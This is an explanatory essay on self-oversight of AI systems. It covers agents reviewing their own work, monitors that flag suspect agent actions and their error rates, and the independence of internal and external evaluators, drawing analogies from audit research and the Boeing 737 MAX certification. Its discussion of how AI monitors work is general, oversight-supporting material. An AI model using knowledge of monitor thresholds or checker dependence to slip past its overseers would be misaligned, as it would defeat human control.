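# Self-oversight in AI: when developers and models check their own work

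## What is self-oversight, and what must go right for it to work?

Self-oversight in artificial intelligence means that a system is checked by its developer, by another of the developer's models, or by the system itself. Examples include a chatbot rereading its own answer for mistakes, a company using one of its models to watch another, and a company testing its new model for dangerous abilities and publishing the results.

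A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a text piece by piece. Claude, GPT and Gemini are families of such models. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can edit files or send emails as well as answer questions. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes an everyday case in which a coding agent writes a change to a program and then reviews it. A monitor is a model or program that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and flags suspect behaviour. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers usually publish the results in a system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards.

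A monitor can miss a harmful action (a false negative) or flag a harmless one (a false positive). Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 80 of the harmful actions and 1% of the 9,900 harmless ones. A reviewer then has 179 flags to check, and 99 of them are false alarms. Many monitors give each action a risk score, and the developer sets the threshold at which an action is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but produces more false alarms. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor could detect every harmful action by flagging all actions.

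### How far the checker stands from the builder

A checker can be separate from the builder in several ways. The checker may gain nothing if the system passes (interests), may not have seen how the builder reached the result (information), may look for faults differently (methods), and may be the product of different people and training data (origin). A new arrangement can change one of these without changing the others.

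A model's check is least separate from its work when both happen in the same conversation. Khullar and colleagues distinguish two versions of this. The model can grade its code in the same response in which it writes it, or in its next response, when a user asks. In a fresh conversation, the model doesn't see the earlier history, and the code appears as if a user had pasted it in, with nothing to mark it as the model's own. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compares this kind of review with one by a subagent, a helper that receives some of the context of the work.

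A second copy of a model runs on the same weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Any fresh conversation involves a second copy in that sense, but the phrase usually means a copy with its own instructions and a standing job, such as watching an agent while it works. A related model, often a smaller or older one from the same developer, shares much of its training data and methods with the model it checks. Another developer's model is more distant, as when Khullar and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rate code that OpenAI's GPT-5 had written. Even then, the company that built the agent may choose the monitor, set its threshold and decide who sees the flags, so the same interests can still shape the check.

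Organisations have a similar range. At one end, the team that built a system tests it. Further along, the testing is done by an internal team that did not build the system, such as a safety group, but answers to the same executives. Internal audit is a company function that checks the company's controls and reports to the board instead of to the managers it checks. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, trace internal audit to the 1930s and call it standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, recommends it but warns that senior management can capture it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, consider it too close to the company to give credible assurance on its own.

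Strictly speaking, self-oversight includes only checks done within the company. But an outsider hired by the developer still depends on it for the contract and the fee, and so is less independent than an outsider appointed by someone else, such as a regulator. *FLARE-AI* (2026) uses the common terms "first-party" for in-house evaluation, "second-party" for contracted evaluation and "third-party" for independent evaluation.

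These labels describe how a checker relates to a system, so one company can have several of them. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) covers 248 sources that appeared after the release of the models they assess. In 20 of them, a developer reported results for both its own model and other developers' models, so it counted as first party for some results and third party for others.

Taking part in a test does not make an outsider independent either. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined a 2025 exercise in which several governments' AI safety institutes tested agents together. Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and the published record contains no case of Kenya running the models. Adan and colleagues say an independent evaluator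 needs freedom to judge and publish without undue influence, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and the means to continue over time.

### Finding, reporting and acting

Separation matters only through its effect on results, and auditing research offers a way to break those results down. Linda DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the probability, in the market's assessment, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2021) describes this as one of the two most cited definitions. The other, from DeFond and Zhang in 2014, describes the end product, equating higher audit quality with "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality". DeAngelo's definition is more useful here because it shows that a check can fail at either discovery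 or reporting.

The chance of discovering and reporting a breach equals the chance of discovering it multiplied by the chance of reporting it once discovered. The multiplication is exact as long as the second rate counts only faults that the checker has noticed. A report that sits in a drawer repairs nothing, however, so self-oversight needs a third factor: the chance that someone with the power to fix the fault acts on the report. If a system has $N$ serious faults, then

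$$\text{faults acted on} = N \times d \times r \times a$$

where $d$ is the detection rate, $r$ the reporting rate and $a$ the share of reported faults on which someone acts.

The example below assumes a system with 100 serious faults and leaves out action for now. Its rates are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Checker | Detection rate | Reporting rate | Faults surfaced |
|---|---|---|---|
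| Insider | 80% | 50% | 40 |
| Outsider | 50% | 90% | 45 |
| Insider who reports more | 80% | 80% | 64 |

The insider notices far more faults than the outsider but surfaces fewer, because it reports only half of what it finds. It would match the outsider at a reporting rate of about 56%, and at 80% it would surface 64 faults. For the outsider to surface 64 at its 90% reporting rate, it would have to raise its detection rate from 50% to 71%, which probably requires much better access. A developer can therefore improve oversight by protecting the people who report, by opening its systems to outsiders, or both. Which helps more depends on which rate is low. If the original insider and outsider both check, and their results are independent, together they surface 67 faults, or fewer if they tend to miss the same ones.

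The ranking can reverse again depending on how many of the reported faults the company fixes. If it fixes half of the 64 faults that the better insider reports privately, but 90% of the 45 that the outsider reports publicly, the insider's work leads to 32 repairs and the outsider's to about 40.

Allegations by regulators and investors suggest that real audits go wrong at both of DeAngelo's stages. Rajgopal and colleagues catalogued the complaints against auditors in 141 enforcement cases from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and 153 investor lawsuits, which often contained several complaints each. Failure to gather enough competent evidence came up in 200 cases, failure to express an appropriate opinion in 156, and lack of independence from the client in 122. Most of the cases were settled, so these failures are alleged rather than proven.

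DeAngelo also had a theory about what keeps auditors honest, which *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out and criticises. An auditor bids low to win a client and expects to recover the loss from later years' fees, so the client gains bargaining power because it can threaten to leave. But an auditor with many clients also stands to lose the others if a cover-up comes to light. Their fees serve as a kind of bond against cheating, so larger audit firms should be more independent. Simunic and Stein object that nobody had shown the cost savings over time that the argument depends on, and that the link between the bond and the chance of discovering a breach is vague. The second objection seems right, because the risk of losing fees gives an auditor a reason to report a breach but does not obviously help it find one. On DeAngelo's theory, an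 in-house safety team is badly placed to be independent, since it is in effect an auditor with a single client.

### Five threats to independence

The accounting profession's international code of ethics, from the standards board IESBA (2024), has a more detailed list of five threats to a checker's judgment. A self-interest threat arises when a financial or other interest sways the checker, as it might for an engineer whose shares gain value if a launch goes ahead. A self-review threat arises when the checker fails to properly evaluate an earlier judgment, made personally or by a colleague, on which the present work relies. An advocacy threat arises when the checker promotes an employer's or client's position so far that objectivity suffers, which is a risk for anyone who writes both the launch announcement and the safety report. A familiarity threat arises when a long or close relationship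 makes the checker too sympathetic or too ready to accept the work. An intimidation threat arises when real or perceived pressure deters the checker from acting objectively. An outside evaluator may also face this pressure if it could lose access to the next model by writing a critical report.

IESBA wrote these categories for people, and they fit language models unevenly. For example, a model owns no shares that could bias its judgment. Self-review carries over most directly, because a model that grades its own code in the same conversation is judging work it has just produced. Roughly, self-review and familiarity mostly lower the detection rate, while self-interest and intimidation mostly lower the reporting rate. Advocacy can lower either. A remedy for one threat may therefore leave another in place. Moving a review to a fresh conversation, for instance, does not stop an executive from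 withholding the result. IESBA's code asks an accountant who faces an unacceptable threat to remove its cause, apply safeguards or decline the work. A developer cannot responsibly decline to test its own model, so it has to rely on the other two remedies.

Accountants also distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. A checker has independence in fact, which IESBA calls independence of mind, when they can reach a conclusion without influences that compromise their professional judgment. They have independence in appearance when nothing about their circumstances would lead a reasonable and informed third party to doubt their integrity or objectivity. That third party need not be an accountant, but must know enough to weigh the facts impartially. An internal safety team may be entirely candid and still lack independence in appearance. A consultancy with no visible ties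 to its client may still lack independence in fact, because it has learned what the client likes to hear. Appearance matters because people outside the company cannot inspect anyone's state of mind and have to decide from the visible circumstances how far to rely on a result.

### The case for and against

One argument for self-oversight is that developers can give their own staff more access than outside evaluators usually get. As of December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators could only send questions to a model and read its answers, whereas a developer can give its staff the weights, the training records and versions without safeguards. Expertise is also scarce, and many experts hold shares in the developers, so a strict ban on conflicts of interest would shrink the pool of checkers. Outside audits can also be slow relative to model releases. Gomez and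 colleagues cite an estimate of one major release roughly every 110 days, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the lightest of their proposed audits would take several weeks to a few months and cost $300,000 to $600,000, with wide uncertainty. By contrast, a model's review of its own work in a fresh conversation takes one extra session, as Song notes, which makes it practical to check far more work than people could read. Internal checking also reduces security risks, since every additional person with access is another route for a leak, stolen weights cannot be recalled, and details of weapons-related tests could help an attacker.

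But self-oversight creates a conflict of interest. A developer wants capable models, quick releases and a strong market position, yet it also decides whether its own model is too risky to release. Brundage and colleagues, who advocate outside audits, point to pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early, and to groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves. They also report that government testers in the United Kingdom and the United States found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. The developers' own checks had therefore not caught everything in those cases. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) compares self-evaluation to a company auditing its own accounts, though it also concedes that regulators rarely have the expertise to design good tests, and it proposes its own method to fill the gap. The comparison is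 mainly about credibility, since a self-check can be correct and still give outsiders little reason to believe it. Outside testing can also draw on more people. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) puts the number willing to test models from outside in the thousands, far more than any company employs or hires. *FLARE-AI* claims that another advantage of outsiders is that they can respond quickly to new problems. That is plausible once a model is public and anyone with an account can probe it, but before release outsiders can test only what the developer lets them see.

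## Do auditors find and report less when they depend on the client?

According to DeAngelo's theory, auditors whose clients can fire them will report fewer of the breaches they find. This is hard to test because researchers usually have no independent record of what an auditor's report should have contained. In an experiment in India, four economists got around this by having industrial pollution from the same chimneys and waste pipes measured twice.

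### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited in three seasons of the year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water discharges, and sent a report to the plant and the state pollution regulator. The scheme had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

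Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants, auditors and the regulator all considered the audits unreliable before the study began. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) per audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

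The economists worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They picked 233 plants at random for the reform and left the other 240 under the old rules. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant. The fee covered the cost of the measurements and left a small profit.
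3. Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the staff would visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

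Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants still under the old rules, without warning their auditors. The table compares the two groups at that point across eight pollutants, using the study's regression estimates.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the legal limit on re-measurement | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit in auditors' reports | 15.5% | 33.1% |
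| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Over-limit readings reported per 100 found on re-measurement | 35 | 86 |

The last row is roughly the detection rate multiplied by the reporting rate. The experiment cannot separate the two, because an auditor who never took a sample produces the same false report as one who took a sample and wrote down a lower number. But the low prices suggest that many auditors did not take samples. Self-interest can therefore lower the detection rate as well as the reporting rate, because an auditor who has already agreed on the answer has no reason to pay for the measurement.

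The false readings clustered just below the limit. For soot and dust, 73% of auditors' readings under the old system were between 75% and 100% of the limit, but on re-measurement only 19% were. Auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously low. Under the reform, the share of auditors' readings in that range fell to 39%, compared with 14% on re-measurement, so some false reporting continued.

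Plants responded to the more honest audits by polluting less. In a survey about six months after the last audits, emissions at plants with reformed audits were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator was much more likely to act on large violations. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

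Every plant in the reformed group got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Accuracy pay started later than the other parts, and when it began, the pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that accuracy pay had an effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, and something else may have changed between the two years.

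The design does rule out the possibility that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that its reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit if the plant was in the reformed group. Extra income alone is also unlikely to have made auditors more careful, since a firm could have spent that income on better work for all its clients.

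### Bias without intent

Selling a reading for less than it costs to take one is probably deliberate. But a group of researchers on judgment and organisations, including Max Bazerman, Don Moore, George Loewenstein and Philip Tetlock, argues that most bias in auditing is unintended, so honest auditors are also at risk. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 1997, made an early version of this argument. It traced many of the profession's difficulties to the power of companies to hire, pay and even fire their auditors. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) called the process "moral seduction", because professionals often don't know how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

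The explanation starts with the ambiguity of accounting. Auditors have to judge, for instance, what an asset is worth when nobody has traded one recently. The client usually proposes a figure, and the auditor decides whether to accept it. An auditor who hopes to keep the client will more readily think of reasons to accept the figure, and those reasons then come to mind first when making the formal decision. The auditor can therefore reach a convenient conclusion and sincerely believe it.

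Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this on 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms. Each auditor read five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those assigned to the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those assigned to the investor. No real client or fee was involved, so an imagined role was apparently enough to shift their judgment. The auditors also had reason to be on guard against bias, because they had recently left Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. Still, the difference in approval rates was modest, and the difference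 in the auditors' own valuations was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

A second experiment tested whether people can set such a bias aside when they are paid to. In groups of four, 112 people played a buyer, a seller and an agent for each in the sale of a company. After advising their clients, the agents each wrote an estimate of the company's value that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if their estimate fell within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by a panel of accounting and finance professors. Sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The gap was almost $8 million, but when asked how much their role had affected their estimates, the agents gave answers that implied a gap of about $1 million.

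Some of these agents received a fixed fee and gained nothing from favouring their client, yet they were not significantly less biased than agents who profited from the sale price. If that holds generally, a flat fee is not enough to make a checker neutral. But the experiment had only about nine agents for each combination of role and payment, so it could easily have missed a difference.

If bias is unintended, it should persist despite some of the usual remedies. People who don't notice a bias cannot correct for it, and the threat of prosecution deters only those who know they are doing wrong. Disclosure may not help much either. According to Management And Accounting Web's summary of a 2002 article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, investors cannot accurately adjust for a conflict they have been told about, and auditors who disclose one may become more biased. One reason, according to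 earlier research described in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009), is that advisers may feel morally licensed to act on a conflict once they have disclosed it.

It is less certain how much of this applies to working auditors. The participants in the second experiment were not professionals, and nobody in any of the experiments faced punishment for fraud. Moore and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and that agents may have matched their private estimates to their public advice just to be consistent. Critics have also asked for more data before any reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier.

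Auditors in Gujarat quickly became more accurate once accuracy was rewarded. This may still fit the psychological account, because their task differed from the one in the laboratory. A pollution reading can be compared with a second reading, and an auditor who skipped the measurement knew it. The agents in the laboratory were judging the value of a company, which is a matter of opinion, and did not know how far off they were. Rewards for accuracy probably work better against faults that the checker is aware of. The Gujarat reform also stopped plants from choosing their auditors, which is close to Moore and colleagues' suggestion to remove partisan ties altogether.

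### Consulting fees and company accounts

Listed companies normally pay their own auditors, so researchers cannot easily compare them with companies that don't. Many have instead looked at how much a company pays its auditor for other work, such as tax advice or computer systems, because this work gives the auditor more to lose if the client leaves. US companies had to disclose these fees from February 2001, and *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) used the first disclosures to look for signs that auditors had become more lenient.

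Frankel and colleagues studied 3,074 companies outside the financial sector. More than 95% bought other services from their auditor, and these made up about half of what the average company paid its auditor. The researchers compared each company's profits with stock analysts' forecasts. A company that matches the forecast or beats it by one cent per share may have done so honestly, but if many do, some have probably used the leeway in accounting rules to get there, a practice called earnings management. Companies that paid high consulting fees were more likely to match or just beat the forecast and less likely to fall just short. Karen Nelson, one of the researchers, said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* that moving a typical company from the lowest quarter to the highest, ranked by consulting's share of total fees, raised its chance of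 meeting or just beating the forecast by 8%.

High-fee companies also had larger discretionary accruals. Accruals are the part of profit that has not come in as cash, and they count as discretionary when they differ from what a statistical model of the industry predicts. A third test looked for suspiciously small increases in profit over the previous year and found no link with fees.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, reached a different conclusion using a different measure, the going-concern opinion, in which an auditor warns that a client may not be able to stay in business. Clients dislike these warnings, so a compromised auditor should issue fewer of them. They found no significant association between going-concern opinions and consulting fees, audit fees or total fees.

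Later findings were mixed. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, compared the fees paid to auditors from 1995 to 2000 by companies that had to correct their published accounts with those paid by similar companies that made no corrections. Fees for designing financial information systems or for internal audit work had no significant positive link with corrections. Companies that bought more tax services from their auditor made fewer corrections, while those that bought more unspecified services made more. The tax result fits the idea that an auditor who does other work for a client learns things that improve the audit.

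The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. A missing going-concern warning becomes obvious if the client collapses, and the auditor may then face lawsuits and lose other clients. DeFond and colleagues think these costs outweighed whatever auditors stood to gain by giving in to a client. An auditor who helps a client find one more cent of profit per share is much less likely to be caught. Auditors could therefore be strict about going-concern warnings and lenient about earnings, and both studies from 2002 would be right.

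Another reason is that discretionary accruals contain more error than the other measures, as Lim and Tan (2008) point out in *Non-audit service fees and audit quality*. They add that two studies from 2003 did not find the link with consulting fees that Frankel and colleagues had reported. They also note that the evidence of harm is stronger for independence in appearance than for independence in fact. Investors react less strongly to the profit announcements of companies that pay their auditors high consulting fees, which suggests they trust those profits less, even though the accounts show little or no damage.

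Lim and Tan also tested whether the effect depends on the auditor. An audit firm that specialises in an industry has more reputation to lose there and can make better use of what it learns from consulting. In a sample of 1,692 yearly observations of financially distressed companies, higher consulting fees were associated with more going-concern warnings from specialist auditors, but not from other auditors. Averaging the two groups could therefore hide both the harm and the benefit of consulting. Specialisation made no difference to the results for accruals, however.

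None of this research shows that payment by the client is harmless, because almost every company in these samples paid its own auditor. The studies only compare auditors who depend more on the client with auditors who depend less. If the basic audit fee already makes auditors lenient, consulting fees might add too little for a study to detect. The companies also chose how much consulting to buy, and those that bought a lot may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure.

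### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit ratings offer a more direct comparison, because the agencies changed whom they charge. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. The large agencies once charged investors for their ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For about four years, issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other, often for ratings of the same bond.

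Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which would have saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest in 1974. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if fees influenced the agency.

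But a higher rating isn't necessarily a less accurate one. An issuer that hires an agency may also give it confidential information, and *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) presents evidence that this happened. After the switch, agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults, and their more optimistic ratings were associated with higher profits later on. Both findings can be true, since an agency may learn more about its clients and still rate them too favourably. Payment by the issuer may have raised the detection rate described in the previous section while lowering the rate of candid reporting.

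A 2011 study by Griffin and Tang, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two teams within a single rating agency. Both assessed collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of debt. One team issued the ratings and was close to the business side, and the other monitored them afterwards. The monitoring team's judgments were more accurate, and where the two teams differed, the difference predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore had more accurate information than it gave to the market.

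Ratings can also be biased when investors pay for them. In an experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants' ratings shifted with the position of the paying investor. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably spot a bad rating.

### Payment, selection and re-checking

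Together these studies are good evidence that a checker's source of income affects what it reports. They are weaker evidence about the effect of payment alone, because whoever pays the checker usually also chooses it. A reform of Italian local government comes closer to testing the effect of choice. Until 2011, Italian mayors picked the professional auditors who reviewed their budgets. The government then introduced random assignment, and each municipality switched when its auditor's term expired, between 2012 and 2015. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, used these staggered dates to compare municipalities that had switched with those still waiting.

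Before the reform, 57% of auditors were reappointed for a second term, and 31% lived in the municipality they audited. Both figures fell to about 1% or less. Municipalities with a randomly assigned auditor increased their debt repayments by 9% and their budget surpluses by 8%, mainly by collecting more property tax. The improvement was larger where the previous auditor had been in a first term and so could still be reappointed, although Vannutelli treats this result as suggestive. The switch also brought in many new auditors, which explains part of the effect in small municipalities. In large ones, where the law required experienced auditors, random assignment still produced sizeable gains. Vannutelli also found larger effects with more expert auditors, so a rule that secures independence by excluding people who know the subject could lose some of the benefit.

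How much auditors are paid matters, as well as who pays them. In Gujarat, the going rate was too low for an auditor to do a proper job without losing money. Yet Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher fees alone would have helped, since auditors could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the plants. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

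Re-checking makes the higher fee useful, because an auditor with a well-paid job has more to lose if someone discovers a false report. The Gujarat data contain tentative evidence that re-checking also works by itself. Audit firms whose clients had recently had an unannounced re-measurement began to report more accurately at other plants under the old system. But Duflo and colleagues expect re-checks alone to have a weak effect while clients can still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency brings in business. They also warn that re-checkers might start to collude with auditors over a period longer than the study's two years.

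Re-checking works best when a measurement can be repeated. A second team can take another water sample, and an outsider with access can rerun a developer's test of an AI model. But a judgment that a client will stay in business through the year, or that a model's remaining risks are acceptable, cannot be checked against a second measurement until something goes wrong, so it matters more who makes these judgments.

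## What happens when firms measure or certify their own compliance?

The plants in Gujarat at least had an auditor between them and the regulator, but in many industries firms have none. The regulator relies on figures the firm produced itself, or lets the firm's employees approve its products on the regulator's behalf.

### Banks' estimates of their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders bear losses before depositors do. Banks generally prefer to hold less capital because they can then earn more per share. Under older rules, a loan to a company usually required the same capital however risky the company was. An international reform of the 2000s let banks use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower is to default, and a formula turns that estimate into a capital requirement. The supervisor approves the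 model, but the bank builds and runs it, and a lower estimate reduces the capital the bank must hold.

German banks moved in stages to rules that let them use their own risk models, so researchers could compare loans under the old and new rules. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, found that banks using their own models systematically understated risk. In an earlier version of the study, actual default rates exceeded predicted rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, or 50 to 100 additional defaults per 10,000 loans.

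Two findings are hard to explain as honest errors in a new model. Banks that stood to gain more from low estimates understated risk by more. Loans made under the model-based approach also carried higher interest rates, even though the banks' official estimates made them look safer. The banks apparently recognised the risk when they priced the loans but understated it to the supervisor. If so, the problem was their reporting rate rather than their detection rate.

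Supervisors can compare predictions with defaults only after some years, and by then the bank may already need capital it doesn't have. In a later review, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which sets capital as a share of everything the bank has lent or invested, regardless of risk. A bank has much less room to manipulate that number. But a safe loan then requires as much capital as a risky one, which gives banks a reason to choose the risky one. They also find that banks have less discretion when their supervisors are more distant from them.

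### Air monitors in Chinese cities

Local governments in China had a similar incentive to report good news about air pollution. The central government set them targets for reducing it and rewarded those that succeeded, but the local governments themselves reported whether they had met the targets, as VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020) explains. The central government then automated the monitors, so local officials no longer controlled the readings.

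Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared reported pollution levels just before and after monitoring became automatic. They ran 654 of these comparisons, using the different dates on which the switch happened. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to breathe in, rose by 35% immediately and stayed up. Installing a monitor doesn't make the air dirtier, so the sudden jump suggests that the earlier figures were too low.

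The increase was widespread. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the estimate was positive in more than 70% of cities, and statistically significant in 33 of those. The new monitors may read higher than the old ones, which could explain part of the increase. But Greenstone and colleagues also found more underreporting in poorer cities, which a change of equipment would not obviously explain. Underreporting was also greater where the air was dirtier, presumably because officials there had more pollution to hide.

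The false figures also misled the public. Online searches for face masks and air filters went up after automation, so people had probably been buying too little protection because they thought the air was cleaner than it was.

Automation worked here because measuring dust requires little judgment. An equivalent machine for a bank would have to predict correctly which borrowers will default.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

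In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new aircraft design, a step called type certification, and every finished plane then needs its own airworthiness certificate. This work takes a great deal of judgment, and the government has never done all of it itself. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) traces the use of private individuals for inspections and tests back to the 1920s. The FAA argues that leaving routine tasks to them frees its own engineers to work on new and safety-critical technology.

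For decades the FAA appointed these people individually, and each dealt directly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a programme that delegated the work to whole companies instead. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the programme at Boeing, which appointed about 1,500 of its employees as "authorized representatives" of the FAA. Boeing paid and supervised them, and their concerns normally went through Boeing managers and advisers before reaching the agency. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers.

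In 2013 the FAA delegated to Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks for its new 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91. The delegated tasks included safety documents for MCAS, new software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings activated it on two flights. The pilots could not regain control, and all 346 people on board died.

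In 2015 one of Boeing's representatives asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS, and in 2016 one asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Colleagues explained the concerns away, and the FAA did not hear about them. Several representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation in a simulator, and that the pilot had considered the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The House committee found no evidence that any of the representatives told the FAA about the simulator result.

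Some of this silence was within the rules, because the representatives had no specific duty to pass on such concerns. But Boeing had reasons to play down MCAS. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, presenting it as a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact", so staff planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a representative agreed. Boeing's lawyer later told the committee that the team had merely decided to keep using the name MCAS, but in the minutes that decision covers only internal use. CBS News reported that Boeing could have lost up to $400 million on its contract with Southwest Airlines alone if the FAA had required simulator training for pilots.

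In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the plane's stabiliser further at low speed. Hours later, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

In a Boeing survey from the same year, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The people who ran the MAX programme knew about the survey but told the committee's staff that pressure was not a significant problem.

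The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and they blame the FAA as well as Boeing. FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's engineers in some disputes, including one about protecting another model, the 787, from lightning. Delegation is not always dangerous. In 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, and between 2010 and 2018 US airlines had one passenger death. The problem with the MAX was that the FAA delegated oversight of a novel system it did not understand to a company that had a lot to lose from explaining it.

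In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to resolve a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Congress had changed the law the month before. Elias reports that the new act banned undue pressure on representatives and told the FAA to require manufacturers to set up confidential channels for employees to report hazards. It also repealed earlier instructions to the FAA to make full use of delegation. *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform*, in Business Traveler USA, reports that the FAA must now approve new representatives itself and appoint safety advisers to communicate with them during certification. These measures address how often employees report the faults they find, since Boeing's engineers had found several of the faults on their own.

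The FAA also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and government inspectors issued certificates in alternate weeks so the FAA could test whether it was safe to return the job to Boeing. The FAA (2026) reported that over eight months production quality looked similar whichever of them issued the certificates, and in July 2026 it let Boeing certify all its MAX and 787 planes again.

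That is a sensible way to test a self-checker, but it has limits. Boeing presumably knew that the FAA was comparing its results, and may be less careful when nobody is comparing. Two checkers can also agree because both miss the same faults. Government inspectors were issuing all the certificates for the MAX when a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines plane mid-flight in January 2024. The FAA then capped production at 38 planes a month and has since raised the limit to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

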